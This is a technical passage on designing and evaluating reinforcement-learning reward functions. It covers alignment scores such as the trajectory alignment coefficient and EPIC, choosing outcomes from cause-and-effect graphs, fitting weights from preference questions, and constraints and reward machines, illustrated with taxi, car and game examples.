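Gilbert and colleagues also want developers to record the features and reward measures they considered and rejected. If the system later behaves badly, they can return to these alternatives. Regulators could use the same record to judge whether the chosen design was reasonable, and people harmed by the system could use it in court. Because the effects of a reward depend on where people use the system, each deployment would need its own report.

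For the example car, the report would list the returns of 10, 0 and −50, the resulting tolerance of one crash per 5.5 trip lengths, and the designer's reasons for rejecting a heavier penalty. It might also include a change in typical trip length as a reason for review. If the operator moved the car from 10 km trips to 2 km trips, the same reward function would tolerate a crash every 11 km instead of every 55 km.

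Gilbert and colleagues support their case with a legal analysis and examples such as video recommendation, traffic and power grids, but not with a trial of the reports. Developers use the template to describe the reward and the possible failures, but it does not list specific calculations such as the indifference point. A developer could therefore complete it and still fail to notice that the reward function ranks a crash above staying parked.

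## Measuring how far a reward function agrees with people

The manual checks that Knox and colleagues propose can reveal that a reward function gets a particular comparison wrong, but they don't show how often it does so or which of two imperfect reward functions is closer to what people want. A designer who wants to choose between candidates, or to know whether an edit has helped, needs to measure how closely each reward function agrees with people.

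### The trajectory alignment coefficient

Muslimani and colleagues designed the trajectory alignment coefficient for this purpose. A person looks at pairs of trajectories and decides which one in each pair is better, or that they are equally good. The designer then calculates the return of each trajectory from the reward function and discount factor, and notes which return in each pair is higher. If a pair consists of gambles, the designer uses expected returns. The score is

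σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

where the letters count pairs:

- P: the person and the reward function agree on the order.
- Q: they disagree on the order.
- X: only the reward function treats the two as equal.
- Y: only the person treats the two as equal.

This is Kendall's tau-b, a version of Kendall's rank correlation that allows for ties. Complete agreement scores 1 and a completely reversed order scores −1.

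In the car example, a person would probably rank a completed drive first, then staying parked, then the gamble with a 10% chance of crashing, and a certain crash last. The reward function ranks the gamble above staying parked but otherwise agrees. Of the six pairs, five agree (P = 5) and one disagrees (Q = 1), so the score σ is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. When there are no ties, the share of pairs in agreement is (1 + σ)/2, or 83% here.

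Ties lower the score less than disagreements do. Suppose the car instead receives 10 for arriving and 0 otherwise. Staying parked and crashing now have the same return, and the gamble, worth 9, still ranks above staying parked. With P = 4, Q = 1 and X = 1, the score is 3/√30, or about 0.55. A reward function that orders half of all pairs correctly would score about 0.71 if it tied the rest and 0 if it got them wrong.

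The formula gives every pair the same weight. A reward function that gave a car −1 for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing would also score 0.67, because only the order of arriving and parking is wrong. But the best policy under that reward function is to stay parked.

Multiplying all rewards by a positive number doesn't change the score. Neither does potential-based shaping, if the runs are endless and start in the same state. Muslimani and colleagues therefore kept the agent's starting cell and the positions of food and water fixed when they collected trajectories for their experiment.

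### Choosing between two reward functions

Muslimani and colleagues tested whether the score helps designers by showing 11 practitioners pairs of reward functions for the Hungry Thirsty gridworld. Participants picked the function that better matched a domain expert's preferences. They could consult the expert's ranking of 12 trajectories and watch a video of each. Each participant did this with the reward functions alone, with their scores added, and with both the scores and a plot comparing the rankings.

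A choice counted as successful if the chosen function trained better agents than the rejected one. Participants succeeded 65% of the time without the score and 93% of the time with it (p = 0.01). The plot raised this only slightly, to 95% (p = 0.006 compared with no score). Without the score, 55% of participants did no better than guessing. Participants also rated the work as less demanding with the score (2.0 on a seven-point scale) than without it (3.2).

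Participants took about half as long with the score, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The comparison also leaves out the time someone would need to rank the trajectories.

However, the researchers produced the "expert" ranking without a human expert, using the task metric (the number of steps without hunger). They then used the same metric to judge the trained agents, so participants who had the score knew which reward function agreed better with the metric used to judge their choice.

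Most of the choices were also between a function that worked and one that hardly worked. In 11 of the 12 pairs listed in the paper, agents trained on the worse function averaged fewer than two steps without hunger per episode, compared with about 30 to 52 for the better one. The study is good evidence that practitioners often can't recognise a useless reward function by reading it and that the score helps them do so, but it provides little evidence about choices between functions of similar quality.

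### Tuning weights with the score in view

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), by Muslimani and researchers at Sony AI, tested the score in a harder task with real human preferences. One of the researchers acted as the domain expert and compared 148 pairs of video clips from Lunar Lander. Another 11 practitioners then watched 15 of these pairs and tuned the eight weights of a reward function to match the expert's preferences, without training any agents.

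All participants could see the return that their current weights gave each trajectory. Six also saw the alignment score, which changed with every edit. The five in the control group could check each pair themselves but had no overall score.

Agents trained on the final reward functions landed on the pad 63% of the time in the group with the score and 20% of the time in the control group. The p-value is 0.042, but from a one-sided test, which looks only for an improvement. A two-sided test would roughly double it to 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The results for individual participants show how few people produced the difference:

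| Score of the final reward function | Saw the score while tuning | Landings on the pad |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | No | 0% |
| 0.41 | No | 0% |
| 0.42 | Yes | 0% |
| 0.61 | No | 0% |
| 0.62 | Yes | 100% |
| 0.64 | No | 99% |
| 0.68 | No | 0% |
| 0.73 | Yes | 17% |
| 0.75 | Yes | 60% |
| 0.76 | Yes | 100% |
| 0.81 | Yes | 99% |

One participant accounted for all the successful landings in the control group. Reward functions with low scores failed and the one with the highest score succeeded, but between 0.61 and 0.73 the score predicted success poorly. The participant whose reward function scored 0.73 gave 1,000 points for a safe landing and nothing for anything else. Such a sparse reward can rank trajectories fairly well and still be hard to learn from.

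Participants with the score also reported a lower workload, by about 30% (p = 0.018). This result doesn't depend on how the agents performed.

Both studies evaluate reward functions mainly by how well the trained agents perform, although the coefficient is meant to capture something that performance can miss. They therefore show that the coefficient can help designers find reward functions that train agents well. Neither tests whether a higher coefficient makes people more likely to approve of an agent's behavior in situations that the performance metric ignores.

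### Training a reward function to maximise the score

Even with the score, participants in the Lunar Lander study changed their weights 44 times on average. The researchers therefore developed Soft-TAC, which lets a computer find the weights from the same kind of comparisons.

Standard training methods improve a formula through many small changes, and they need to know whether each change helps. The original score is unsuitable because a small change to a weight usually leaves every pair in the same order, so the score stays the same. Soft-TAC replaces the count with a smooth average over all pairs:

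soft score = average of y × tanh(α(G₁ − G₂))

Here G₁ and G₂ are the returns of the two trajectories, and y is 1 if the person prefers the first and −1 if they prefer the second. Tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, and α sets how sharply it does so. With α = 1, a pair contributes 0.1 if the preferred trajectory's return is higher by 0.1, 0.96 if it is higher by 2, and −0.96 if it is lower by 2. Training minimises 1 minus the soft score. If there are no ties, every contribution approaches 1 or −1 as α grows, so the soft score approaches the original one.

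The usual alternative is the cross-entropy loss, which treats a larger gap in returns as a more confident prediction of the person's choice. Its penalty for a wrong prediction grows without limit. If the preferred trajectory's return is 10 points lower than the other's, the cross-entropy penalty is about 10, whereas the Soft-TAC penalty for one pair can't exceed 2. A single mislabelled comparison can therefore keep pulling a cross-entropy model in the wrong direction, while Soft-TAC gradually stops responding to it. But Soft-TAC also stops responding to a correct comparison that the model gets badly wrong.

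The researchers proved that, with error-free comparisons and α approaching infinity, the best reward functions under Soft-TAC are exactly those that agree with every comparison, if any exist. They also proved that labelling errors don't change the best solution as long as each label is more likely to be right than wrong. The experiments used an α of 1, so the proofs don't strictly apply to them.

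| Task | Measure | Soft-TAC | Cross-entropy | Standard reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | Landings on the pad | 70% | 50% | 100% |
| Reacher, a robot arm | Return | −23.3 | −30.6 | −3.5 |
| Hopper, a one-legged robot | Return | 1,011 | 991 | 2,540 |
| Gran Turismo 7, a racing game | Best lap | 270.7 s | 277.7 s | 276.0 s |

On average, Soft-TAC did better than cross-entropy in all four tasks, but the difference was statistically significant only in Gran Turismo. In the other three tasks, both methods did much worse than the standard reward. In Gran Turismo, the comparisons came from lap times rather than people, and training adjusted only one weight, for progress along the track. Soft-TAC raised this weight to about 7, while cross-entropy settled at about 0.5.

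Those two reward functions show that close agreement on recorded trajectories does not ensure a good policy. Their alignment scores were almost identical, at 0.97 and 0.965, yet their agents' lap times differed by seven seconds. In Lunar Lander, the reward functions that Soft-TAC learned scored between 0.81 and 0.88 and the standard one scored only 0.62, but agents trained on the standard one landed on the pad more often on average.

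The researchers also used Soft-TAC to teach two driving styles, aggressive and timid, from experts' rankings of 79 races by aggressiveness. Agents with the aggressive reward averaged 24 collisions per race, and those with the timid reward averaged 1. Part of this difference arises because the researchers picked the versions from each training run that best showed the intended style.

The timid reward functions had alignment scores of about −0.27, so they disagreed with the experts more often than they agreed, but the agents still drove as intended. Training could change only the weights for overtaking and collisions, and could not make either negative, which may have prevented closer agreement with the experts.

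### How many comparisons the score needs

Muslimani and colleagues tested how well a small set of trajectories could stand in for a large one. They scored 54 reward functions for Hungry Thirsty on 1,200 trajectories and again on smaller sets, then compared the resulting rankings.

| Trajectories in the small set | Average rank correlation with the large set |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 |
| 12 | 0.83 |
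| 25 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.98 |
| 500 | 0.99 |

A correlation of 0.83 means that two reward functions were ranked in the same order about 91% of the time. Ranking twelve trajectories takes little work, although they form 66 pairs. But Hungry Thirsty has a tiny grid and four rewards, and this test compares the score only with itself, so a stable score may still fail to predict which agents people will like.

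*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* reports a more demanding test. In each round, a language model wrote ten reward functions, and the system trained agents on the five with the highest alignment scores. A second model, which can interpret video, then compared the trained agents in pairs. The researchers collected 400 of these comparisons from all runs and checked whether scores based on smaller samples could predict which agent in a pair the model had chosen.

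The predictions were comfortably better than guessing only once the sample contained about 100 comparisons. A run of the system collected at most 40, ten per round for up to four rounds, so the researchers concluded that their filter had probably contributed little. More than 100 may be needed, because the samples came from the same 400 comparisons used to test the predictions.

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* reports a more encouraging result from the same game, where the average score hardly changed between samples of 25 and 100 comparisons. However, each average came from 30 random samples, which evens out their errors, and a designer usually has only one sample. If a reward function truly agrees with people on 80% of pairs, its score should be 0.6, but chance would typically move it up or down by about 0.13 with 40 independent comparisons, or 0.08 with 100.

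### Distances from a known correct reward

If a correct reward function already exists, a researcher can compare another one with it without asking people to rank anything. This is most useful for testing methods that learn reward functions from data. The researcher hides the correct reward function from the method, lets it learn its own, and measures how much the two differ.

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) explains why training an agent on a learned reward is not enough to check that reward. Suppose a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first, C second and B last. An agent that can reach A will go there and look reliable. If something later blocks the way to A, the agent will go to C, the state the user likes least.

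Their measure, EPIC, ignores differences that never affect the best policy. It has three steps.

**Remove any potential-based shaping.** For a move from state s to state s′, EPIC adjusts the reward as follows (leaving out actions for simplicity):

adjusted reward = R(s, s′) + γ × mean reward from s′ − mean reward from s − γ × mean reward overall

Each mean is an average over moves to randomly chosen states. Suppose there are two states with potentials 0 and 3, γ is 0.9, and the true reward is always 0. Shaping gives 2.7 for moving from the first state to the second. The mean reward is 1.35 from the first state, −1.65 from the second and −0.15 overall. The adjusted reward is 2.7 + 0.9 × (−1.65) − 1.35 − 0.9 × (−0.15) = 0, the same as without shaping.

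The researcher calculates both sets of adjusted rewards for a sample of moves and finds their Pearson correlation, ρ, which measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. Multiplying either reward function by a positive number doesn't change ρ.

**Turn the correlation into a distance.** The formula is √((1 − ρ)/2), which gives 0 for equivalent reward functions and 1 for opposite ones.

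Gleave and colleagues compared two reward functions in a small grid, where both lead to the same best route when every move works as intended. If the agent sometimes slips, one of them makes a detour worthwhile because it heavily penalizes falling off a cliff. The EPIC distance between the two was 0.27, although agents trained in the version without slipping could have behaved identically.

They also tried correlating the returns of whole episodes, which is closer to the trajectory alignment coefficient. In a task with random starting positions, this gave a distance of 0.56 between a sparse reward and a shaped version of it. The distance should have been 0, but shaping had subtracted a different amount from the return for each starting position.

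EPIC comes with a guarantee. If an agent follows the best policy for the wrong reward function, the return it loses is at most

16K × ‖R‖ × distance / (1 − γ)

where ‖R‖ measures the size of the correct rewards. K is at least 1 and grows if the sample under-represents moves that the agents make. With γ = 0.99, the distance is multiplied by at least 1,600 times the size of the rewards, so the guarantee is useful only for very small distances. In practice, the distance was more informative than this suggests. In a maze task, two learned reward functions with distances below 0.1 trained agents almost as good as those trained on the correct reward, while two with distances above 0.4 trained poor ones. The same was true after the researchers moved a wall.

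EPIC removes shaping by averaging rewards over moves between arbitrary states, including impossible ones. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, give the example of a home robot teleporting across a room. Such a move never appears in a learned reward function's training data, so the reward the function assigns to it is likely to be arbitrary. Their measure, DARD, uses a model of the environment to restrict the averages to moves that are possible or nearly so.

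In a simulated robot arm task, DARD ranked two learned reward functions correctly and EPIC did not. Agents trained on the first function earned 82 points, and those trained on the second earned 33. EPIC placed the second closer to the correct reward, at a distance of 0.165 compared with 0.182 for the first. DARD placed the first closer, at 0.050 compared with 0.064. DARD also worked with a learned model of the environment in place of the simulator. Wulfe and colleagues found that DARD is unsuitable when all nearby moves have similar rewards, because it then mostly measures noise. This happens, for example, when a robot takes very short time steps and its reward changes smoothly with distance.

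Gleave and colleagues point out that no distance between reward functions can guarantee that they lead to different results in every environment. For example, if the next state is random whatever the agent does, all policies are equally good under any reward. *STARC* (2023), by Skalse, Farnik and colleagues, avoids this problem by defining distances for a particular environment. The method removes shaping, scales both reward functions to a standard size, and measures the distance between them. A small distance limits how much return an agent could lose by improving its behaviour under the wrong reward, and a large distance means that a substantial loss is possible. EPIC guarantees only the limit on loss when the distance is small.

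| Measure | What it compares the reward function with | What else it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory alignment coefficient | People's comparisons | Trajectories to compare | Misses faults that don't affect those trajectories |
| EPIC | A correct reward function | A sample of moves | Uses rewards for impossible moves |
| DARD | A correct reward function | A model of the environment | Sensitive to noise when nearby rewards are similar |
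| STARC | A correct reward function | The environment's rules | Applies only to that environment |

Most designers have no correct reward function to compare theirs with, since they would use it if they did. For them, the coefficient is the only one of these measures that can show whether a reward function matches what people want. EPIC and its successors can still help check whether a simplified or learned version differs from a reward function the designer already trusts.

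### Which trajectories to rank

All these measures depend on the behaviour in the sample. Gleave and colleagues demonstrated this with a reward function called Mirage, which they designed to defeat EPIC. It matches the correct reward everywhere except near one distant spot, where the reward is higher than at the real goal. Random agents rarely visited that spot, and expert agents almost never did. EPIC gave a distance of only 0.017 for random agents' moves and 0.00005 for experts' moves, even though agents trained on Mirage performed very poorly. A mixture of expert and random moves revealed the problem, with a distance of 0.397.

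For the same reason, Muslimani and colleagues recommend ranking trajectories that differ clearly in behaviour. In Hungry Thirsty, they took four trajectories each from agents with low, medium and high scores on the metric. In Lunar Lander, they used trajectories from agents trained on different reward functions. Some pairs showed two successful landings, and the expert preferred the faster one. Others showed two failures, and the expert preferred a quick crash to a long hover that was bound to end in a crash, because the quick crash used less fuel. Pairs of failures test the lower part of the ranking, which matters while an agent is still learning.

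Designers can also save time by showing shorter clips. In Gran Turismo, scores based on segments of at least 500 steps were close to those from full races, which lasted 2,040 to 12,407 steps. Scores from shorter segments were less similar. But the experts judged whole races, so this doesn't show that they would give the same answers after watching only 500 steps.

None of these studies had people rank gambles, although the definition allows them. Without the gamble, the reward function in the car example would score a perfect 1. A designer who ranks only recorded trajectories therefore still needs to calculate the indifference point by hand, or describe gambles in words and ask people about them.

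### Whose preferences count

People often disagree about which trajectory is better. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, ten people familiar with the game compared pairs of agents, and any two of them agreed 78.5% of the time. If there are no ties, one person's choices would score about 0.57 against another's. The model that interpreted video agreed with people 74.1% of the time, a score of 0.48. A reward function that scores 0.9 against one person may therefore have captured preferences that many others don't share.

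The trained agent can also depend on whose ratings are used. For Reacher, the Soft-TAC study trained a separate reward function on each of seven people's ratings. The average return ranged from −13.3 with one person's ratings to −48.4 with another's. Some people may have rated less carefully, or they may have valued something other than the task's standard reward. The returns alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

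Muslimani and colleagues warn that the score can mislead if the recorded preferences don't reflect what the person believes. They leave the problem of combining several experts to future work. Pooling everyone's comparisons can hide a serious conflict. For example, if passengers supply 80% of the comparisons for a self-driving car and pedestrians supply 20%, a reward function that always agrees with the passengers and never with the pedestrians has a pooled score of 0.6. Scoring the two groups separately would give 1 and −1, making the conflict obvious.

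## Building a reward function from stated objectives and preferences

An alignment score can show a designer that a reward function doesn't match people's preferences, but the designer still has to write a better one. Shi and Knox propose a procedure for turning an ordinary-language description of a task into a weighted sum of outcomes. Its three steps are finding measurable outcomes, choosing which of them to reward, and fitting the weights. A self-driving taxi can illustrate all three.

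### From objectives to measurable outcomes

The designer lists what the taxi should do and asks why each item matters. Avoiding traffic matters because traffic makes the trip longer, and avoiding tolls matters because tolls cost money. The designer keeps asking until the answers are things that people want for their own sake, then looks for a way to measure each one. Shi and Knox give these examples for driving:

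| Initial objectives | Fundamental objective | Measurable outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid traffic and roadworks | Minimise time | Trip duration |
| Avoid tolls, take fuel-efficient routes | Minimise cost | Trip cost in dollars |
| Drive safely | Minimise collisions | Peak acceleration or jerk (how suddenly acceleration changes) |
| Drive smoothly | Minimise passenger discomfort | Passenger satisfaction score |

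This step removes some of the shaping that designers add without noticing. A penalty for traffic would discourage the taxi from joining a short queue on the fastest route, but a penalty for trip duration would not.

Peak acceleration is a doubtful measure of collisions. By a rough calculation, a 1,500 kg car that hits an 80 kg pedestrian at 50 km/h slows by only about 2.5 km/h. If the impact lasts a tenth of a second, the car decelerates at about 7 m/s², similar to emergency braking. A taxi that brakes hard to avoid a pedestrian could therefore score as badly as one that hits them.

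Shi and Knox suggest remedies for three common problems. If an objective has no measure, the designer can break it into more concrete parts. If the agent could exploit a measure, the designer can use several, chosen so that exploiting all of them at once would require nearly the intended behaviour. If nobody can observe an outcome during training, the designer can measure something that causes it. For example, a simulator has no passengers to survey, so the designer can record how hard the taxi brakes instead.

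### Choosing a small set of outcomes

The first step usually produces more outcomes than the designer wants in the formula. Some are hard to measure, and many overlap because one causes another. The second step uses a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effect. The following simplified example leaves out collisions and uses invented effort scores.

| Outcome | Direct causes | Effort to measure |
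|---|---|---|
| Trip duration | None in the graph | 1 |
| Peak acceleration | None in the graph | 2 |
| Trip cost | Duration and acceleration, which affect fuel use | 4 |
| Passenger satisfaction | Duration and acceleration | 10 |

Suppose the reward has to account for duration, trip cost and satisfaction. Measuring all three directly takes 15 units of effort. Under Shi and Knox's definition, a reward function covers an outcome if it includes that outcome or covers all of its direct causes. Duration and peak acceleration are therefore enough to cover all three outcomes, and measuring them takes only 3 units. Duration alone is not enough, because satisfaction also depends on acceleration.

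Measuring the causes does not always take less effort. If measuring acceleration took 20 units, it would be better to measure duration, trip cost and satisfaction directly. Because long trips also lower satisfaction, this set includes both a cause and its effect, and the weights must not penalise the same delay twice.

A designer can find the cheapest set in a larger graph by treating the arrows as one-way roads from the root causes to the required outcomes, and each selected outcome as a roadblock. Shi and Knox prove that a set covers all the required outcomes if and only if it blocks every route. The cheapest such set is called a minimum cut, and standard algorithms find it efficiently. If some costs or causes are unknown, the designer can start with a plausible set and replace expensive outcomes with cheaper causes until the total fits the budget, though this may miss the cheapest set.

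### Can a cause stand in for its effect?

In the lecture slides, Knox advises designers to "Specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them." The second step seems to conflict with this advice, because it can replace passenger satisfaction with the things that produce it.

Replacing passenger satisfaction with trip duration and peak acceleration is harmless under strict conditions. Suppose satisfaction always equals 10 points minus 0.1 for each minute of the trip and 1 for each m/s² of peak acceleration. A reward function that subtracts the same amounts for duration and acceleration then ranks all trips in the same order as satisfaction does. Random variation in passengers' moods doesn't change the ranking of policies, as long as it averages out and the taxi can't influence it.

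The graph doesn't guarantee these conditions, because it records only which outcomes affect which others. It may also leave out a cause. The example graph has no tolls, so a taxi trained on duration and acceleration would take an expensive toll road to save a minute. The reward function still covers trip cost by the formal definition, even though avoiding tolls was on the designer's original list.

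Feedback between outcomes can cause a similar problem. Shi and Knox note that trip time and collisions affect each other, but their method doesn't allow cycles in the graph. They keep the arrow from trip time to collisions because trip time can be measured first, and delete the other. If the graph showed no other cause of collisions, trip time alone would cover them, and a reward function that rewarded only speed would pass the check.

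*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, illustrates how badly rewarding a means can go wrong. In its example, an agent spends most of its time waiting in a state with a reward of 0. It then reaches an intermediate state, where it loses 1 point per step, and from there it can move to a goal with a large reward before returning to the start. If the wait averages 100 steps and the goal gives 100 points, a full round takes about 102 steps and earns 99 points, or 0.97 per step.

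Suppose the designer gives 5 points for the intermediate state because it leads to the goal. A full round earns 105 points, or 1.03 per step, but staying in the intermediate state earns 5 per step. An agent that maximises this reward never leaves that state. Under the true reward, it loses 1 point per step, which is the worst possible result.

Shi and Knox's definition would prevent this mistake if the graph were complete, because a valid set would have to account for both causes of reaching the goal, entering the intermediate state and then leaving it. But a designer who forgot to include the second cause in the graph would get no warning that it was missing.

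Rewarding the causes of an effect instead of the effect itself is safest when the designer can check how the two are related. A taxi company could train in simulation with a reward based on trip duration and acceleration, then survey passengers on real trips to see whether they rank those trips in the same order as the reward function does.

Shi and Knox also allow the designer to add shaping terms for causes further up the graph if the chosen outcomes give the agent too little to learn from. This reason for adding causes is harder to defend, because it puts shaping back into the reward function, and they warn in the same paper that shaping tends to build in people's ideas about how to do the task. Keeping these terms in a separate shaping reward would avoid the problem.

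### Fitting the weights with preference questions

The third step sets the weights by asking somebody to choose between imaginary trips. With duration and peak acceleration as the two terms, the return of a trip is

G = −w₁ × minutes − w₂ × peak acceleration

Only the ratio between the weights matters, so the designer can scale them to add up to 1. This leaves one unknown, w₂, which lies between 0 and 1. Each question below compares a faster trip with a smoother one.

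| Faster trip | Smoother trip | Passenger's choice | Remaining range for w₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 min, 4 m/s² | 21 min, 3 m/s² | Smoother | 0.5 to 1 |
| 20 min, 4 m/s² | 23 min, 3 m/s² | Faster | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 20 min, 5 m/s² | 25 min, 2 m/s² | Smoother | 0.625 to 0.75 |

In the first question, the smoother trip takes one more minute and reduces peak acceleration by 1 m/s². A passenger who prefers it must give acceleration more weight than time, so w₂ must be greater than 0.5. In the second question, the same reduction adds three minutes. The passenger refuses, so w₂ must be less than three times w₁, and therefore less than 0.75. After the third answer, the designer knows that the longest delay this passenger would accept for each 1 m/s² reduction is between 1.7 and 3 minutes.

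Each question halved the range, so ten would reduce it to about a thousandth of its original width. With more weights, the remaining possibilities form a many-sided region instead of a line. Each answer cuts the region along a flat boundary, and the method chooses a question whose boundary passes through the centre. The number of questions grows only slightly faster than the number of weights, and each tenfold gain in precision adds a fixed number of questions.

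Inventing the trips makes this efficiency possible, because recorded trips might not include the comparison the designer needs. The designer can also round the numbers to make the question easier to answer.

### What the fitted weights assume

Each question divides the remaining possible weights, so either answer leaves some that fit. Shi and Knox present this as an advantage because the answers can never contradict each other, but it also means the method can't detect a mistake.

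Suppose the passenger's true w₂ is 0.7, but they answer the first question wrongly. The remaining range becomes 0 to 0.5, which excludes the true value. If they answer the next two questions correctly, the range narrows to between 0.375 and 0.5. The designer concludes that a reduction of 1 m/s² is worth at most one extra minute, when it is really worth 2.3. Soft-TAC fits weights to many comparisons at once, so correct answers can outweigh an occasional error. To catch such an error with Shi and Knox's method, a designer would have to repeat some questions or add a few as checks.

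The method also gives every unit of an outcome equal weight, but passengers may care a great deal about a reduction in acceleration from 5 to 4 m/s² and hardly notice one from 2 to 1. The designer can often handle this by changing the feature, for example by counting only acceleration above 2 m/s². Attitudes to risk are harder to include. A linear penalty for duration makes a certain 30-minute trip exactly as good as an even chance of 20 or 40 minutes, but a passenger with a train to catch may prefer the certain trip.

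The questions in this framework compare trips whose outcomes are certain, so the designer would still need to calculate an indifference point for collisions.

Turning the result into a reward for each step can also take extra work. A penalty for duration is simple, because the taxi loses the same amount at every step. Peak acceleration is a maximum, not a sum, so the state has to include the highest acceleration so far, and the taxi loses points whenever its acceleration exceeds that value.

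Shi and Knox prove that the minimum cut gives the valid set with the lowest total weight, and they rely on known results for the number of questions. They report no experiments, and nobody has yet shown that designers can draw adequate graphs, that people can answer the questions reliably, or that the resulting reward functions are better than ones written by hand.

### EARS: preferences without running the environment

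*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) introduces a related method, Experience-Free Autonomous Reward Specification (EARS), which has been tested in experiments. EARS is designed for tasks in which trying out a policy is expensive or dangerous, so it builds the reward function before any agent acts.

EARS begins with a structured conversation between two language models, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator. They receive a short description of the task and a list of what the agent can observe. They propose objectives, discard those that can't be measured from the observations, and write the rest as short programs that calculate features. They also estimate the possible range of each feature's total over a whole run.

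EARS then draws random totals from these ranges to create imagined runs. For a pandemic policy, one run might combine few critical cases with a long, strict lockdown, and another might combine more cases with looser rules. Each question compares two runs that differ in at most two features, to make the choice easier to understand. EARS chooses the pair on which the candidate reward functions disagree most, then fits the weights to the answers. Some imagined runs could never happen, but preferences between them still help to estimate the weights.

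Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested EARS on three simulated tasks: setting lockdown rules in a pandemic, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and controlling a fleet of automated cars in motorway traffic. Each task had two known reward functions to recover. The researchers measured success with the trajectory alignment coefficient, comparing how the recovered and true reward functions ranked 500 simulated runs.

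When the answers came from the true reward function, with some random errors, EARS used 2,000 comparisons per reward function. It scored 0.73 and 0.94 on the pandemic task and 0.74 and 0.71 on the insulin task. The insulin scores fell to 0.44 and 0.07 when the researchers skipped the conversation and used the raw observations as features.

These scores are probably somewhat optimistic. The true reward functions could not evaluate imagined runs directly, so the researchers fitted a substitute judge to the true ranking of 500 runs. They used the same 500 runs for the final test, which means the judge's answers contained information about the test.

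A second experiment avoids this problem and is closer to how people might use the method. The researchers showed a language model the code of each true reward function and had it write a very detailed description, including the trade-offs. They then gave this description either to a model that wrote a reward function directly or to a model that answered EARS's questions.

| True reward function | Written directly | EARS |
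|---|---|---|
| Pandemic, with a penalty for tightening rules when infections are low | −0.14 | 0.32 |
| Pandemic, without that penalty | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Insulin, focused on health risks | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Insulin, focused on treatment cost and risk of death | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Traffic, focused on speed and safe distances | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Traffic, focused on speed alone | 1.00 | 0.97 |

When a model wrote a reward function directly from the detailed description, the result was often not aligned. For the first pandemic reward function, the model scored no better with the description (−0.14) than with no description of the reward (−0.08). For the first insulin reward function, the description raised the score only from 0.16 to 0.21. In other cases it helped greatly, raising the score for the second insulin reward function from −0.20 to 0.84.

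The pandemic example suggests that one reason is that the description was vague about a threshold. The true reward function subtracts up to 10 points when the government tightens the rules, but only if fewer than 0.5% of people are infected, critically ill or dead. That is as much as it subtracts for 100 steps of the strictest lockdown. The description gave the size of this trade-off correctly but gave the threshold only as "negligible or very low" infections. A model that used a different threshold could rank many runs wrongly.

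EARS scored poorly on the first traffic reward function, at 0.20. With a less detailed description, like one a careful person might write, its score fell to −0.03, while direct writing scored 0.27. On the first insulin reward function, however, EARS scored 0.85 with the same kind of description, and direct writing scored only 0.27.

EARS also achieved results similar to those of two methods that learn from recorded runs, and it needed no more comparisons than they did. This doesn't prove that imagined runs are as informative as real ones, because EARS also had specially designed features and fitted a simpler formula.

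No people answered the questions in any of these experiments. At ten seconds each, 2,000 comparisons would take a person more than five hours. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also leave open whether people can reason well about impossible runs. They didn't train agents on the recovered reward functions because training was too expensive, and a high alignment score doesn't guarantee a good agent.

### Stating a requirement as a constraint

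A designer can state some requirements as constraints instead of weighing them against other goals. For example, a building manager may want to spend as little as possible on energy while keeping every room within a comfortable temperature range. If the designer makes that range a constraint, there is no need to choose a penalty for each degree outside it.

Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues (2026), in *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?*, tested whether a strict constraint avoids the need to tune a penalty weight. They first used a planner that predicts the effect of each heating and cooling setting and picks the best one. In 30 training scenarios, the best penalty weight did 0.2% better than the constraint. On 48 new buildings, the same weight did 3.9% worse, because comfort cost more to maintain in some of them and the planner let temperatures drift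 out of the required range. A weight ten times as large matched the constraint, because the penalty for breaking the requirement then always outweighed the savings.

The constraint is the better choice only if people value comfort more than what they give up for it. When the researchers lowered the value of comfort in the final score, a suitable penalty did up to 28% better than the constraint.

For learning agents, the constraint replaced the weight with other choices. Chen and colleagues trained agents in three ways, with only two long runs of each:

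- **A fixed penalty:** The agent never learned to meet the comfort requirement reliably.
- **A correction to each action:** A model of the building replaced unsuitable actions with the nearest acceptable ones. The agent kept rooms comfortable from the start, but its energy use worsened late in training.
- **An adjustable penalty:** The weight rose while discomfort exceeded a threshold. This gave the best final results, but the designer had to choose the threshold and how fast the weight changed.

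A threshold can still be easier to choose than a weight, because it often has a physical meaning. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong (2025) note in *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* that reward functions for walking robots have had as many as 16 terms, with 11 different hand-picked values. With their method, ROGER, designers instead set limits, such as a maximum tilt of about 10 degrees. If tilt is the only constraint and the robot is at half the limit, speed gets 75% of the weight and staying level gets 25%. At the limit, staying level gets all the weight. A simulated 60 kg robot trained this way almost never exceeded its limits.

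### Stating a requirement as a rule

Other requirements concern the order of events. A taxi should earn its reward for reaching the destination only if it has already picked up the passenger, but a reward that depends on position alone would be the same whether or not the passenger is aboard.

A reward machine solves this by adding a small memory. For the taxi, it could have three states: waiting for the passenger, carrying the passenger, and finished. Picking up the passenger moves the machine from the first state to the second. Arriving at the destination then moves it to the third and gives the reward, while arriving without the passenger changes nothing.

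Designers can also write such requirements in temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until". *LTL and Beyond* (Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues) describes how to translate many of these rules into reward machines automatically. Its examples, from a game world, include "Always avoid zombies" and a rule for building a bridge by collecting wood and iron in any order and then using a factory. But reward machines can't represent requirements that depend on an infinite sequence of events, as *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) points out.

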